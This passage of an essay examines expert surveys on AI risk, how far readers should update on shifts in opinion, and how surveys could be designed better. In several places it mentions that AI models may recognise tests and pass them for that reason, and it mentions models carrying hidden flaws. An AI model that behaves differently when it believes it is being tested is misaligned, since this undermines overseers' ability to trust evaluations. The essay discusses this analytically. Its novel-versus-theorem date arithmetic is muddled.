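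But they could have thought that alignment already gets enough money, or that the other problem gets far too little. One reader suspected that some people had divided a fixed budget while others had asked for more of everything. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, and the rest leaned towards spending less. In essays they wrote for the summit, attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going and whether they could rely on AI systems to do alignment research, and it would have been good to ask about both in the survey.

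In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published twelve interviews with current and former employees of leading AI companies, which SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented.

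The most recent poll could easily be mistaken for evidence that concern about AI is falling. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century. That is lower than the 51 per cent in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, and the Hugging Face incident happened between the two polls. But the polls asked different questions of people recruited in different ways, and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of about 10 points.

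### How far a shift should move a reader

If a new survey finds that more researchers than before think alignment is easy, Bayes' rule gives how much a reader should update. She starts with her odds that researchers have made real progress, meaning that they have found methods that would work on systems much more capable than today's. She then multiplies those odds by the probability of such a shift if there has been real progress, divided by its probability if there has not.

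Suppose, for illustration, that the reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of real progress since the last survey, or odds of 0.25 (1 to 4). She also thinks real progress would produce a shift like this 60 per cent of the time. Without progress, the shift could still happen because new people answered, the form changed, or models became better at recognising tests and so passed more of them. If she puts the chance of a shift without progress at 50 per cent, the shift is 60/50, or 1.2, times as likely with progress as without it. Multiplying her odds by 1.2 raises them to 0.30, which is a probability of 23 per cent.

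A better survey would rule out some of these other explanations. If that lowers the chance of a misleading shift to 20 per cent, the ratio is 3. Her odds then rise to 0.75, a probability of 43 per cent. The table shows the results for three starting points.

| Chance of real progress before the survey | After a shift, ratio 1.2 | After a shift, ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 14% |
| 20% | 23% | 43% |
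| 50% | 55% | 75% |

The better survey is also more informative when opinion doesn't shift. With the ratio of 3, there would be no shift 40 per cent of the time if there had been real progress, and 80 per cent of the time if there hadn't. The reader should then halve her odds, which lowers her probability of real progress from 20 per cent to 11 per cent. With the weaker survey, it falls only to 17 per cent.

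A second survey with the same result may count for less than the first. Two independent surveys, each with a ratio of 3, would together raise her estimate from 20 to 69 per cent. But if both shifts came from researchers who had read the same reassuring test results, the second survey would add almost nothing.

For a survey like the AI Impacts series, the weaker ratio seems more reasonable. The four-way table of breakthroughs and rises in confidence gives about the same ratio if taken at face value, although that table is fragile. A ratio of 3 would be plausible if the same respondents had changed their minds and could point to evidence that a model couldn't have produced by recognising that it was being tested.

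The direction of the shift may also be misleading. Researchers sometimes make progress by finding out why their methods fail, as Razborov and Rudich did for P versus NP, and experts polled soon afterwards could rate the problem as harder. The move towards "harder" between the 2016 and 2022 surveys might partly reflect this kind of progress. Allowing for this lowers the estimated probability that real progress makes researchers say alignment is easier, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

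### The case for asking anyway

Grace and colleagues write that AI researchers' predictions are one piece of evidence and should not be taken as a reliable guide to the truth. Probably the most important other use of surveys like theirs is to record disagreement. In 2023, 64 per cent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI. Someone who heard only from the most confident people on either side would not know how common this mixed view was.

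Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A survey that asks experts only for their best guesses records the disagreement but not how uncertain each expert is.

Surveys can also help funders choose between projects. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and tractability (how much progress further work is likely to bring), then multiplied the two ratings to rank the areas by promise. This is more useful than a single rating for the whole of alignment, because funders pay for work on particular methods. The two ratings still need to be published separately. If an area's promise rises from one survey to the next, researchers may have found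 it more tractable, or they may only think it matters more.

Finally, some survey questions can be scored within a few years. In 2023, AI Impacts asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Sixty-one per cent thought this unlikely or very unlikely. Taking the middle of each answer's range gives an average probability of about 36 per cent. That forecast will have a Brier score of 0.41 if users can know the true reasons and 0.13 if they can't. To settle the question, someone will have to decide how to tell a true explanation from one that is only plausible.

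Respondents to the 2023 survey also expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. AI systems did the mathematics within three years, so a 20-year gap would mean AI could write such a novel by 2006, and it couldn't. This is a reason to be cautious about the respondents' sense of which problems are hard, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about alignment.

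### What a better survey would ask

A better survey would invite the same people back each time, add a new sample, and report the two groups separately. Asking the same people again makes small changes easier to detect. A pollster using two separate random samples needs nearly 1,600 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point change in opinion. If the same people answer both times, and 10 per cent move one way and 5 per cent the other, about 470 are enough. The organisers would need to track who dropped out, and to reach researchers at AI companies who no longer publish.

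Every question should have a "don't know" option, and the question's wording should stay the same from one survey to the next. When organisers want to change the wording, they can give the old version to a random half of the sample and the new version to the rest. AI Impacts did this in 2023, when it added an example to its description of safety research and found that it made no difference.

A survey could ask for the probability of a specific failure under two levels of effort, instead of asking how hard alignment is. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland came close to this in late 2025 with a Delphi study of 272 experts. The experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, first on current trends and then assuming reasonable, cost-effective precautions. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), they put the chance of a catastrophe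 above 10 per cent for 18 of the risks on current trends, but for only five with precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable harm.

The difference between an expert's estimates of the risk on current trends and with more safety effort is more informative about difficulty than either estimate alone. Suppose two researchers both put the risk of losing control of AI at 40 per cent on current trends. If one thinks doubling the safety effort would reduce it to 10 per cent and the other thinks it would reduce it only to 38, they disagree strongly about how hard alignment is, but a question about overall risk would not reveal this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that some experts in the Delphi study expected precautions to help very little against misaligned AI, while others thought current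 systems had no real goals to misalign. Survey organisers should ask about those beliefs separately.

The survey should also include questions about several events that will be settled before the next round. It could ask for the probability that an outside team will correctly classify at least 18 of 20 models within a month, when 10 of them have a hidden flaw, or what share of the performance gap a weak supervisor will recover on a named set of tasks. Respondents would build up a record of Brier scores, which would show whether the more accurate ones were more or less hopeful about the larger problem. A bad record would be a reason to give someone's view less weight, although a good one would not prove that they were right about superintelligence.

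Some organisers settle vague questions by asking a later panel whether the event has happened. That can work if everyone knows they are predicting the panel's opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported such a forecast as if it were an ordinary probability, and corrected the wording after readers objected.

It would also help to ask respondents why they changed their answers, and whether their reason would still hold if the models they had in mind could tell when they were being tested. A few control questions about other open problems would help show whether a change in opinion is specific to alignment. If researchers become more hopeful about alignment, P versus NP and fusion power by the same amount, they have probably changed their view of how useful AI is for research in general. If they become more hopeful only about alignment, the cause is more likely to be something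 in that field. The organisers should publish the results within weeks, with the anonymous individual answers, so that others can recount them.
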